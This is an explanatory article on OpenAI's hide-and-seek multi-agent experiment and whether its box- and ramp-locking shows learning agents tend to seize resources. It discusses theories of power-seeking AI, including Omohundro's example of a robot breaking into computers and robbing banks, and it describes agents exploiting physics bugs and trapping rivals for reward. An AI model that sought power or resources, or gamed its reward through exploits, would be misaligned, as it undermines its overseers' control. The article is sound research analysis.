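# Emergent tool use and resource control in open-ended multi-agent training environments

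## The question and the terms it needs

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a small virtual world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers earned reward for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for handling the boxes or ramps, but during training the agents learned to seize these objects, fix them in place and keep them from the other team. The paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, distinguishes six phases of strategy, each of which put new pressure on the opposing team to adapt. "Emergent" here means that the behaviour appeared during training without anyone programming it or attaching a reward to it.

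Other research groups have trained agents that take things from rivals, hold territory, or collect more objects than they can use. These are all forms of resource control, which is behaviour that secures an object, place or stock for later use or keeps others from using it. Some writers on the risks of AI see these cases as early, small-scale evidence that learning systems with many different goals will tend to acquire resources. Others think the agents did what the rules of their games made advantageous, and that little follows about other settings.

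### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. A hider that happens to stop behind a box, and so collects more reward than usual, becomes slightly more likely to stop behind boxes. The policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here it is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A hider's policy might take the positions of nearby boxes and players as input and output a command to grip a box.

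An episode is one complete play of a game, from reset to end, such as a single round of hide-and-seek. At the reset the simulator sets up the world afresh, so an agent cannot carry a box over from one round to the next. Whatever it secures can only help it before the round ends. Training pushes up the average, over many episodes, of the total reward

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number usually a little below 1, makes later reward count somewhat less than earlier reward.

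This sum explains how an agent can learn an action that is not itself rewarded. Suppose a hider locks a box across a doorway at step 30, and the box keeps the seekers out from step 100 onwards. The hider gets no reward for locking the box at step 30, but the algorithm credits an action with the reward that comes after it. Over many episodes, hiders get more reward in rounds with a locked box than in rounds without one, so the policy shifts towards locking. The scoring rule ignored boxes, but the agents could still learn to use them because doing so led to reward.

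In self-play, agents train against current or past copies of themselves, as when a chess program plays both White and Black and learns from both sides. Self-play can produce an autocurriculum, a sequence of ever harder problems that competing agents create for each other by improving. In hide-and-seek, for example, once seekers can get past a barricade, hiders who were safe behind it have a new problem that nobody had to design. Open-ended training is a wider category that covers any training in which the tasks or the opponents keep changing, so that new behaviour can keep appearing. It doesn't require self-play, since a program could instead generate a new game whenever the agent has mastered the old ones.

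### Why different goals might call for the same means

These experiments are of wider interest because of an older idea. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One was a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The standard illustration is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that even this robot would try to gather space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps a system achieve almost any goal. In the fuller version of the example, the robot needs computing power to run its search and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

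Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a system does better to acquire a resource early, partly because it can use the resource for longer and partly because the first to arrive can keep others out. The second advantage matters a good deal in multi-agent games. Denial is resource control that benefits an agent because a rival loses access, not because the agent uses the resource itself. For example, a hider with no use for a ramp may still gain by locking it so that seekers can't use it.

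Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name and form, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that attaining certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A single game samples very little of either range.

Bostrom credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of many other projects, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. An agent that pursues an aim only because it is useful should stop when it is no longer useful, just as people who file taxes only to avoid trouble would stop if the tax office closed.

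Bostrom also attached conditions that later summaries tend to omit. A resource's value depends on what the agent can do with it, and therefore on the available technology. Acquiring resources takes effort, and an agent without easy ways to acquire or convert materials may often do better not to try. A latecomer may also find that competitors have taken everything. Bostrom conceded that strategic considerations among powerful rivals might qualify the thesis in ways that nobody yet fully understood. His clearest case for unlimited acquisition was a superintelligence with no serious rival, a very different situation from a game between two evenly matched teams.

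The thesis and the experiments also differ in why agents acquire resources. Bostrom's agents do so because they recognise a reason to, and he expected more intelligent agents to recognise such reasons more reliably. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to lock ramps without recognising any reason to, because locking often preceded reward. The two kinds of agent may behave the same way in a familiar setting but quite differently in a new one.

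### Hide-and-seek as evidence

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) defended a version of instrumental convergence. It applies to systems that have advanced abilities, make plans using a model of the world, and accurately represent in that model what gaining power would bring. He argued that if such a system plans in pursuit of aims its designers did not intend, one should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too. He then wrote that rudimentary AI systems already offer examples of "discovering" (his quotation marks) the usefulness of acquiring resources, and gave the hide-and-seek experiment as the example.

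He explains that what the agents do with boxes and ramps in that world can make a large difference to the reward. In that sense the boxes and ramps are resources, and both teams have an incentive to control them. The agents learned behaviour that fits this.

Carlsmith hedged the example more than its later reputation suggests. He granted that the environment is very simple and that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to the agents. The doubt about planning matters because his hypothesis is about planners, and an agent that locks ramps by trained reflex falls outside it. In a note, he observed that competition gives an agent reason to control things its opponents would find useful, such as ramps, even when it has no obvious use for them itself. He reasonably thought this could bear on conflicts between humans and AI systems, but it also means that some of the resource control in hide-and-seek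 may depend on having opponents.

The designers were not trying to discourage the agents from seizing things. Carlsmith's impression, which he said he had not checked against the project's history, was that they had built the set-up to see whether tool use would emerge. They put potentially useful tools into the world but did not foresee some of the uses. OpenAI's announcement of the work said that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The experiment cannot show how hard it would be to train the seizing away. Carlsmith treated that as an open question and allowed that it might be fairly easy for developers who were actually trying.

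The claim has since appeared in general reference works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. These works present hide-and-seek as an example of reinforcement learning systems gaining options by acquiring and protecting resources, mostly without the caveats.

Sceptics accept the description of what the agents did but attribute the behaviour to the design of the game. The designers filled an arena with objects that block sight or give access, let the agents fix those objects in place, and gave two teams opposite scores. The objects are valuable because of these rules. Sceptics see no evidence here that a machine asked to fetch coffee would try to acquire anything beyond the coffee, since the agents only learned to use directly useful tools and keep them from an adversary. They also argue that if agents take an object only after a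 rival has learned to exploit it, the behaviour looks like a response to a particular threat, because a general tendency to acquire should appear earlier. However, the same underlying reason could lead a far-sighted agent to act early and a short-sighted one to act late.

The sceptics' explanation is nearly the same as Carlsmith's. He too said that the agents took the boxes because the boxes affected the reward. The two sides disagree about how often the world outside the game resembles the game, and hide-and-seek provides almost no evidence about that. Carlsmith did not really claim that it did. He relied instead on the ordinary observation that money, computing power, energy and influence are useful for a very wide variety of objectives to extend the argument beyond the game.

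### Three claims and how to test them

Much of the confusion goes away once "the agents learned to acquire resources" becomes three claims. A little notation helps. Let $G$ stand for a game, including its rules, its objects and the current behaviour of everyone else in it, and let $R$ stand for the reward of one agent. Compare the best average total reward the agent could reach if it may take control of some object with the best it could reach if the rules prevented this:

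$$\Delta(G,R) = V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{barred}}$$

The difference $\Delta$ cannot be negative, since an agent that is free to take the object can always leave it alone. When $\Delta$ is positive, the agent benefits from controlling the object, and the object is a resource in Carlsmith's sense. Because $G$ includes the other players, $\Delta$ changes as they improve. For example, controlling a ramp may gain the hiders nothing while the seekers cannot use it, but a great deal later in training, once the seekers can.

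**The discovery claim** is that where $\Delta(G,R)$ is above zero, agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to discover this without being told. Support would come from agents that start with random behaviour, receive no reward for handling objects, and still learn to control them in run after run. The support would be stronger if the behaviour faded when researchers retrained the agents under rules that made control useless. Evidence against the claim would be games in which control is clearly advantageous but training fails to find it, or finds it only after the designers add a bonus for touching objects or choose starting positions that help. Some such failures are certain to exist, because trial and error can only reinforce behaviour that an agent happens to try, so it is more useful to ask how much help the designers had to give.

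**The breadth claim** is that $\Delta(G,R)$ is above zero for most goals in most rich environments. Hide-and-seek is at best a very small instance of this convergence, since both teams had reason to control the same objects, but the seekers' goal is the hiders' goal with the sign reversed. A proper test would sample many goals and environments, without picking them for features like lockable boxes, and count how often agents gain by taking control of resources. It would weaken the claim if agents consistently took control in contests over scarce goods but not when they worked alone, had plenty, or pursued other kinds of goals. "Most" also requires a way of counting goals, and critics dispute the one used in theorems on power-seeking.

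The size of $\Delta$ matters as well as its sign. Bostrom imagined an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, becoming slightly more certain each time, as long as it had nothing better to do. Acquiring resources therefore technically helps even with this modest goal, but a small penalty for effort would remove the advantage. Treating such tiny gains the same as large ones would make the breadth claim too easy to satisfy. Carlsmith similarly observed that most people would cross a street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but few find it worthwhile to try to found a billion-dollar company.

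**The persistence claim** is that training leaves a tendency to acquire resources that continues where acquiring them no longer helps. It does not follow from the other two claims. An agent might learn to take resources whenever they are useful, in a world where they nearly always are, and still stop promptly when they are no longer useful, like Bostrom's taxpayer. Conversely, an agent trained in one peculiar game could keep a habit of hoarding even if hoarding helps in hardly any other game. Carlsmith mentioned in a note that a system might come to seek power for its own sake because power had accompanied good performance in training, but set this mechanism aside to focus on power as a means.

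To test persistence, researchers have to move a trained policy into a setting where $\Delta$ is zero and watch what it does. Continued acquisition is weak evidence if the agent loses nothing by it. The test is stronger when collecting each unnecessary object takes time or reduces reward, and when there is a second policy for comparison, trained in the new setting from the start. If the transferred policy keeps collecting objects at a loss while the comparison policy leaves them alone, the behavior has persisted after it stopped being useful. The agent must also stay competent in other respects. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent remains skilled in a new setting but pursues something that was only correlated with reward in training. An agent that can no longer act competently and picks up objects at random does not qualify.

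## Hide-and-seek: how agents learned to lock boxes and ramps

Hide-and-seek is mostly relevant to the discovery claim, because it is a single game with one pair of opposed goals. How well it supports that claim depends on the exact rules. For example, if either team could undo any lock, locking a ramp might be of little use. Bowen Baker and six colleagues at OpenAI built the game. In 2020 they presented their paper on it, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

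### The rules

The game takes place in a square arena inside a physics simulator. Each team has one to three members. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms. The simulator generates a new layout for every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one set of movements. The boxes are too tall to climb from the floor, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), but an agent can use a ramp to get onto a box or over a wall.

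At each step, an agent can move, turn, grip objects and lock them in place. It can grip only an object that is close by and in front of it, and the object then moves with the agent until the agent lets go. Both teams can lock objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The designers added locking as a game rule on top of the physics simulator, and a single command can fix even a heavy object in place.

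All members of a team get the same reward at each step. Hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the reverse. Agents also lose reward if they go too far outside the play area, which keeps hiders from running away. The designers added no bonus for exploring.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 steps (40%), and only the remaining 144 count towards either team's score.

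This preparation phase gives the hiders a large advantage. For 96 steps they have every box and ramp to themselves, they lose no reward for being seen, and the seekers can never unlock what they lock. Omohundro argued that whoever reaches a resource first can often keep others out. Here the rules guarantee that the hiders get there first and let them keep the seekers out with one command. The designers didn't reward seizing objects, but their rules made it easy and secure.

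### The training method

Hiders and seekers all run the same policy network, so they have the same learned skills. Each agent acts only on its own observations and its own memory of the episode so far.

An agent receives a list of numbers, such as the positions and velocities of objects and players, rather than a camera image. The program blanks out anything behind the agent or out of its line of sight. Because the number of boxes varies, the network processes each object separately and then combines the results through attention, which weighs the objects against one another using learned weights. The order in which the program lists the boxes doesn't matter.

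A second network, the value network, predicts how much more reward an agent will collect. It is used only in training, not to choose actions, and it receives the whole state of the arena, including objects and players that the agent cannot see.

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), plays a large batch of games with the current policy and then compares what followed each action with the value network's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage, $A$. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average over the batch of

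$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the new policy gives to an action divided by the probability the old policy gave it, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. If an action turned out better than predicted, $A$ is positive and PPO raises the action's probability, but it gains nothing by raising the probability beyond a factor of $1+\epsilon$. A few lucky games therefore can't change the policy much. A new habit needs support from batch after batch.

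The value network also helps with the long delay between locking an object and benefiting from it. Suppose a hider locks a ramp at step 30. No reward arrives before step 97, and the lock may not affect rewards until after step 140. But if the value network has learned that hiders do badly when a ramp is loose near their shelter, its prediction rises as soon as the hider locks the ramp, and PPO can credit the action with that rise. Access to the full state improves the prediction, because a hider inside a shelter often can't see where the ramps are.

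OpenAI set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.998. A reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps about 82% of its weight, so rewards from long after the preparation phase still have a large effect on training.

### Six stages of strategy

The agents begin by moving randomly. Seekers first learn to chase hiders and keep them in view, while hiders learn to run away and put walls between themselves and the seekers. Neither team uses objects much yet. Running doesn't reliably protect hiders, because seekers can run too and may still see a hider who stays ahead.

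After about 25 million episodes, hiders start to build forts by dragging boxes together, against walls or across doorways, and locking them. They learn to do this because seekers chase them. A seeker that has learned to follow a hider anywhere on open ground can't follow it through a locked box, and a fort completed during the preparation phase can protect the hiders for all 144 rewarded steps.

That left seekers with a score of −144 in any episode where the fort held, and nothing they had learned so far could improve it. They couldn't drag the walls away because the hiders had locked them. After another 75 million episodes, seekers learned to push a ramp against a fort, climb it and drop in. The long wait is understandable, because a seeker earns nothing extra until it sees a hider, and to do that it has to grip a ramp, bring it to the right wall, let go, run up it and come down on the other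 side.

Hiders learned to counter the ramps after only about 10 million more episodes. During the preparation phase, they moved the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from the fort, and locked them there. Sometimes they brought the ramps inside the fort instead. The fourth stage probably came so soon after the third because the hiders could already grip, drag and lock objects, and only had to apply those skills to ramps.

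OpenAI's team had expected forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. They thought ramp defence would be the last stage, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. Training continued for a long time without a new strategy until, at about 380 million episodes in total, seekers began what the team called box surfing. A seeker moves a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it across the arena to the fort, where it can see or jump over the wall.

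Box surfing depends on two features of the rules that nobody had thought about together. A lock stops a ramp from moving, but agents can still climb it. An agent's movement command applies a force to its body even when it is off the ground, so an agent standing on a box can grip the box and move it along. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told Quanta Magazine.

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort, so a seeker at the top of a ramp had no box to ride. Quanta reported that surfing began at almost 390 million games, slightly later than the paper's figure, and that the defence against it emerged at 458 million games, or about 110 billion steps at 240 steps per game.

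The order of events matters for the discovery claim. Two ramps stood in the arena from the first episode, and hiders could have locked them without losing any reward. Yet ramp defence did not become part of their strategy during the roughly 75 million episodes when they built forts and seekers could not yet get over the walls. It appeared shortly after ramps became dangerous, as the sceptics' reading would predict.

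### What the movement and locking records add

People describe the stages by watching recorded games and naming what they see. Baker's team also measured how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many of each they locked, separately for the preparation phase and the whole episode.

The preparation phase makes these figures easier to interpret because seekers can't move during it, so the hiders must have moved any ramp that changes position. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of programs that choose training environments automatically, used the same reasoning in a modified version of the game with two hiders and two seekers. It treated a rise in total ramp movement as the sign that seekers had started dragging ramps to the hiders' barricade, and a rise during preparation as the sign of the hiders' defence.

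OpenAI's records of box movement and locking reflect the later stages. Agents moved boxes much further during the main part of the game once seekers learned to surf, and the number of boxes locked during preparation rose as hiders learned to prevent surfing. OpenAI acknowledged that distances are limited as evidence because they don't show direction. A hider that drags a ramp into its own fort may move it as far as one that drags it to the far edge, so someone still has to watch the games to tell which happened.

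*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* notes that many of the strategies also required coordination between teammates. The hiders shared a score, which was enough to make them coordinate without being assigned separate tasks, because any gap in the fort lowered it for all of them equally.

### The value of a locked ramp

A simple calculation shows how much the agents stood to gain, ignoring discounting at first and assuming that seekers know how to use ramps.

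Suppose the hiders build a fort but leave a ramp loose. The seekers bring it to the wall and get in after 44 rewarded steps, and they keep a hider in view for the 100 steps that remain. The hiders score

$$44 - 100 = -56.$$

If the hiders had locked the ramp out of reach and the fort had held, they would have stayed hidden for all 144 rewarded steps and scored 144. Locking the ramp would therefore have raised their score by $144-(-56)=200$. They would have lost no reward by locking it, because that happens in the preparation phase, when no one earns anything.

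More generally, if seekers break in after $k$ rewarded steps and keep the hiders in sight from then on, the hiders score $k-(144-k)=2k-144$. Locking the ramp would have raised their score by $288-2k$. This gain is larger the earlier the seekers break in, up to a limit of 288.

Most episodes won't go like this, of course. If seekers manage to break in with a ramp in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the average gain from locking is about

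$$\Delta \approx p\,(288-2k).$$

While seekers can't use ramps, $p$ and $\Delta$ are both zero, so training doesn't reinforce locking them. With $k=44$, locking the ramp gains the hiders an average of 10 points per episode if the seekers succeed in one episode in twenty, and 100 if they succeed in one in two. Because the incentive grows as the seekers improve, hiders can learn to lock ramps without anticipating anything, as long as they occasionally lock one by chance while the seekers are getting better at using ramps.

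Discounting reduces these amounts without changing the conclusion. Seen from step 30, with $\gamma=0.998$, the 200 points shrink to about 145.

Locking a ramp doesn't directly reduce a hider's reward, but it does take time, and hiders have only 96 steps to prepare. A lone hider that spends 60 of them dragging ramps may not finish its fort, and the seekers would then walk in through the gap, making the lock useless. Ramp defence helps once hiders can build quickly enough to have steps left over, which is another reason to expect it to emerge after fort-building.

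### Objects for use and objects for denial

Hiders benefit from locking a fort wall and from locking a ramp in different ways, although seekers can't move either one once it is locked. This difference affects how much we can infer from the experiment about other settings.

We can distinguish using an object from denying it to a rival by imagining that the object had disappeared from the arena instead of coming under a team's control. If the team would have been worse off, it was using the object, but if it would have been just as well off, the control was denial, because all the benefit came from the rival's loss of access.

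| Object | Team in control | If the object disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the wall of a fort | Hiders | They would lose their cover |
| Ramp placed against a fort | Seekers | They would lose their way in |
| Ramp locked at the edge of the arena | Hiders | They would lose nothing |
| Box under a surfing seeker | Seekers | They would lose height and mobility |
| Spare box locked before building | Hiders | They would lose nothing |

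Locks on fort walls are a slightly mixed case. Hiders lock the walls to stop seekers from pulling them away, but this also protects the hiders' own use of the walls.

Hiders lock ramps to keep seekers from using them, so without seekers they would have no reason to do it, whatever their other goals. Blocking a doorway with a box is different, because it could help with many tasks that an agent performs alone. Ramp-locking is therefore good evidence about contests, but weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that controlling resources is useful for a wide range of goals.

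In the last stage, hiders that had locked two ramps also locked as many as nine boxes, including boxes their fort didn't need. This is the closest the game comes to indiscriminate acquisition. The earlier stages suggest that the hiders were blocking an unforeseen exploit. Seekers could still climb the locked ramps and then ride any loose box, so hiders had to lock every box to stop them. Without that history, the behaviour might well look like hoarding.

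### How much experience discovery took

Adding up the intervals between the first four stages puts ramp defence at about 110 million episodes. In its discussion of scale, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives a higher figure for the same stage, 132.3 million episodes or 31.7 billion frames, where a frame is one step of the simulation. The difference probably comes from a different run or a stricter test of when the stage is complete. By either count, the agents needed far more games to learn this defence than a child would.

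Batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update, also affected whether agents learned ramp defence. In OpenAI's comparison, runs with batches of 32,000 samples or more reached ramp defence, while runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 didn't reach it in the episodes allotted. Increasing the batch size beyond 32,000 saved time but didn't much change the number of episodes needed.

Noise is a likely reason, because whether a locked ramp helps in a given episode depends on the layout, what the seekers do and whether the fort holds. This makes the lock's effect hard to detect in a modest number of games. Averaging over more games makes the direction of each update more reliable. A laboratory with a smaller budget could have run the same game under the same rules and concluded that hiders do not learn to defend against ramps. The discovery claim is that learning tends to find control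 where control is advantageous, and in this case that tendency depended on an amount of computing that few groups had in 2019.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the first four stages in *SRL*. They used the same environment, network and PPO settings as OpenAI but wrote their own training software, because OpenAI had not released its system. Their agents went through running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps, and reached ramp locking up to five times faster than OpenAI's agents. Yi Wu co-wrote both papers, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it does make it unlikely that the behaviour came from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training software. The replication ends before box surfing, so there is less evidence for the two final stages.

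Mei and colleagues also tried an arena with twice the area. The episode stayed the same length, so hiders had the same 96 steps to find and secure objects spread over more ground. With equal computing resources, hiders took almost twice as long to learn to lock ramps. They still had a reason to do it, but the extra searching made successful attempts rarer.

A smaller version of the game, with one room in a corner, one box and one ramp, produces the same sequence. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), hiders block the door with the box and lock the box in place, seekers bring the ramp to the wall, and hiders then either pull the ramp into the room or push it well away from the wall and lock it. These agents had more help than OpenAI's, since each received the full state of the game and the training method chose useful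 starting situations for episodes, but they still got no reward for touching the ramp.

All these agents started from nothing and spent much of their training learning how to move and what boxes and ramps do. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS group, describes agents that already know such things because they run on a pretrained foundation model, a general-purpose network that has already learned from a vast body of data. They play a version with one hider and one seeker, in which the hider finishes preparing the scene before the seeker takes over. They work from rendered first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. Their network doesn't change between games. Instead, after each round of five games, the agent in each role reviews its own play and adds written lessons to a "playbook" that it consults in later rounds.

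In the MirroS experiments, hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. This took at most 20 and 50 games respectively, compared with about 25 million and 100 million episodes for OpenAI's agents. The MirroS researchers warn against reading this as an efficiency ratio. Their agents already knew about ramps and shelters and had to work out how to handle them in this particular world, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover that objects could be used in these ways.

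The slow experiment is therefore more informative about the discovery claim. An agent that has learned from human writing may lock up a ramp because people have described doing such things, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether reward alone would have led it there. *AgentGarten* also compares only two milestones with OpenAI's, making a shelter and finding a way over a wall, and both are cases of use. It leaves out ramp locking, the clearest case of denial in the original game.

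How quickly the original agents learned also helps show what kind of ability they had. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them the ability, found in humans and higher animals, to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. OpenAI's hiders needed some 10 million further episodes to respond to ramps, even though they could already drag and lock objects. An agent that understood why it had locked the boxes would presumably have responded sooner. The delay is more consistent with a policy that reward had shaped step by step for this arena than with a planner looking for things to control.

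## Hide-and-seek under changed rules

If reward shaped the agents' habits for one arena, a different arena should produce different habits. Baker's team retrained agents from scratch in more than a dozen altered versions of hide-and-seek and reported most of the results in the appendices of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Many of the changes affect how much an agent gains by controlling an object, so the variants help show how far the behaviour depends on the environment's design.

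A missing stage has two possible explanations, though. Control may no longer raise the reward, in which case $\Delta$ is zero and there was nothing to discover. Or control may still raise the reward, but the agents did not learn it in the training time allowed, which would count against the discovery claim.

### Walls, team size and random layouts

In the standard game, the simulator generates a new layout for every episode. Baker's team removed this variety piece by piece, kept the batch size constant, and counted how many of the six stages appeared.

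| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
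| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The researchers concluded that randomness helps agents discover tool use, which is hard to find because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. The stage counts support a narrower claim, since agents with random walls went through all six stages even when each team had one player and the boxes never varied. Agents missed stages only when the walls were removed. Because the researchers removed the walls instead of fixing them in one place, the comparison can't separate the effect of random walls from the effect of having walls at all.

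Hiders also have more to build when there are no walls, and a lone hider has to do all of it. In the sample games the paper illustrates, a lone hider builds a fort from two boxes and an interior wall, whereas a fort in the open takes three boxes. When hiders lock boxes to prevent surfing, teams of two and three lock 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider.

A lone hider also faces only one seeker, so a single box held between them blocks the view. Two of the three lone-hider versions without walls ended with hiders running away while carrying a box as a shield. This may be the better strategy in that game, with little to gain from locking anything, or a fort might have scored higher but training converged on the shield instead. We can't tell which from stage counts alone. Either way, the hider controls the box only while using it, and neither stores anything nor denies the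 seeker anything.

### Escape routes and physics exploits

Hiders had found a version of the shield trick before the game took its final form. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers, describes early builds in which the ground stretched out forever. Hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it, away from the seekers, for the whole episode, and they always won. Baker's team then enclosed the play area and added the penalty for leaving it.

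The hiders learned to build forts in a game where the designers had removed an easier way to win. On the endless plain, a hider that could already stay out of sight for all 144 rewarded steps gained nothing by locking a box. Whether locking is worthwhile depends on the objects and on the other strategies available, which the designers determined in this game.

Dharna and colleagues recount from OpenAI's blog post that hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which made the physics engine pass it through the wall, where neither team could reach it. This behaviour makes sense as a way of denying seekers the ramp, since a tendency to accumulate things would not lead an agent to push one out of the play area.

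*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also lists box surfing among the exploits. The designers left it in, and the last two stages would probably not have appeared if they had fixed it.

The exploits are, however, some of the best evidence for the discovery claim. Nobody designed the ramps to pass through walls, but the agents learned to move them through without a hint, because doing so raised their reward. Fort building is weaker evidence, because a sceptic can say that designers who supply boxes, locks and doorways have more or less written the fort into the game.

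### Different locks, boxes and arenas

Some changes preserve the advantage of a locked fort but make such a fort harder to discover by chance. Baker's team tried giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, and they tried lowering the minimum number of elongated boxes from the standard three. They report that either change can "drastically" increase the amount of experience needed for training, but they give no figures. The likely reason is that random play produces a working fort less often. A hider can't correct a box that a teammate has locked in the wrong place, and short boxes leave more gaps to fill.

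The training method matters too. When Baker's team limited the value network to what the agent itself could see, agents learned to use ramps but did not learn to defend against them within the same computing budget. The rules of the game had not changed, so controlling the ramps by locking them would still have raised the reward, but training missed this strategy. Other training choices mattered less. For instance, agents with separate networks still reached all six stages but needed more games.

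A smaller "quadrant" arena gives a cleaner test of what the hiders had learned to achieve. It has a room in one corner with one or two doors. Two boxes start inside the room, and a single ramp starts either inside or outside it. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. Hiders learn to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them, and seekers learn to drag the ramp to the room's outer wall and climb over. Because the hiders can't lock the ramp, they drag it into the room before they block the doorways. In one recorded game, a hider fetches the ramp while its partner pulls a box out of a corner and passes it over.

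In the standard game, which allows ramp locks, hiders lock the ramps far from their fort. When locking ramps was banned, they learned another way to keep the ramp away from the wall. Training therefore taught the hiders to keep the ramp away by whatever means worked, rather than to lock objects in particular.

Hide-and-seek strategies are harder to learn in a larger arena. *AutoDIME* used a quadrant arena widened from 6 to 9 metres, which more than doubles its area. Under every training condition, agents soon learned to chase and to barricade themselves, but ramp use and ramp defence sometimes appeared only with the help of a "teacher", a program that picks the agents' training environments.

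### Food as a second goal

So far the hiders have been rewarded only for staying out of sight. Baker's team next added food to see whether a second goal would change where hiders built. Five pellets lay close together in the middle of the arena, and each could yield +1 per step to the whole team. Hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, when they were close to the food and no seeker could see any hider.

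The hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area and then build their fort around the food. Their food intake changed with the contest, falling while the seekers were learning to chase, rising once the hiders could build forts, levelling off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rising again when the hiders learned to defend against them. The fort gave the hiders cover and secured a supply of food for their own use, though they still received no reward for moving or locking boxes.

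Moving the food made the task harder. When a hider ate a pellet, another appeared elsewhere in a central square. Three hiders with eight elongated boxes faced two seekers. The hiders had to enclose the whole square, because the next pellet might appear outside a fort built around the current one.

Whether they did so depended on its size. The arena has side $L$. A fence around a square of side $s$ has length $4s$.

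| Side of the food square | Length of fence | What the hiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| $L/6$ | $0.67L$ | To enclose the square, after $1.5\times10^{10}$ samples |
| $L/5$ | $0.80L$ | To enclose the square, after $4.5\times10^{10}$ samples |
| $L/4$ | $1.00L$ | To ignore the food and build a small fort for themselves |

Lengthening the fence by 20% tripled the experience needed, and lengthening it by another 25% ended the behaviour. Perhaps eight boxes can't enclose the largest square in time, and the hiders were right to give up. But training could also have missed a feasible fence, because trial and error tends to get stuck when agents must do worse before they can do better. Hiders that already have a safe small fort must first build large, leaky ones, where seekers can see them and they lose both the hiding reward and the food.

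The first possibility would fit Bostrom's caveat about resources that are hard to acquire. A valuable resource was present throughout training in the $L/4$ game, and the hiders learned to leave it alone.

### Trapping the rivals instead of guarding the food

The next variant drops hiding. In the food protection game, 50 pellets are scattered over a central square two thirds as wide as the arena. Each pellet a seeker collects gives the seekers +3 and the hiders −3. There are three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes. Only the hiders can move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they must stand still for the last 60, while the seekers collect food.

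Baker's team expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner of the arena and fenced them in, using two boxes to make the trap secure. This "was completely surprising to us", the team wrote. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box and placed it without blocking its teammates' way out.

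The geometry helps explain this. A fence around the food would have to be about $2.7L$ long, more than two and a half times the length of the fence that agents failed to build with eight boxes in the moving-food game. The two arenas may differ in scale, but the difference in length is large. In a corner, the arena's walls form two sides of the trap, and a couple of boxes can form the rest.

The team also varied a penalty for hiders that went too close to the outer wall, which it had introduced to keep them in the region with the food. When the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, as in the original version, the trap took about $7\times10^{10}$ samples to emerge. Without any penalty it took half as many, $3.5\times10^{10}$, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, it took $1.4\times10^{11}$, and the hiders stayed near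 the centre and used an elongated box as a pole to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

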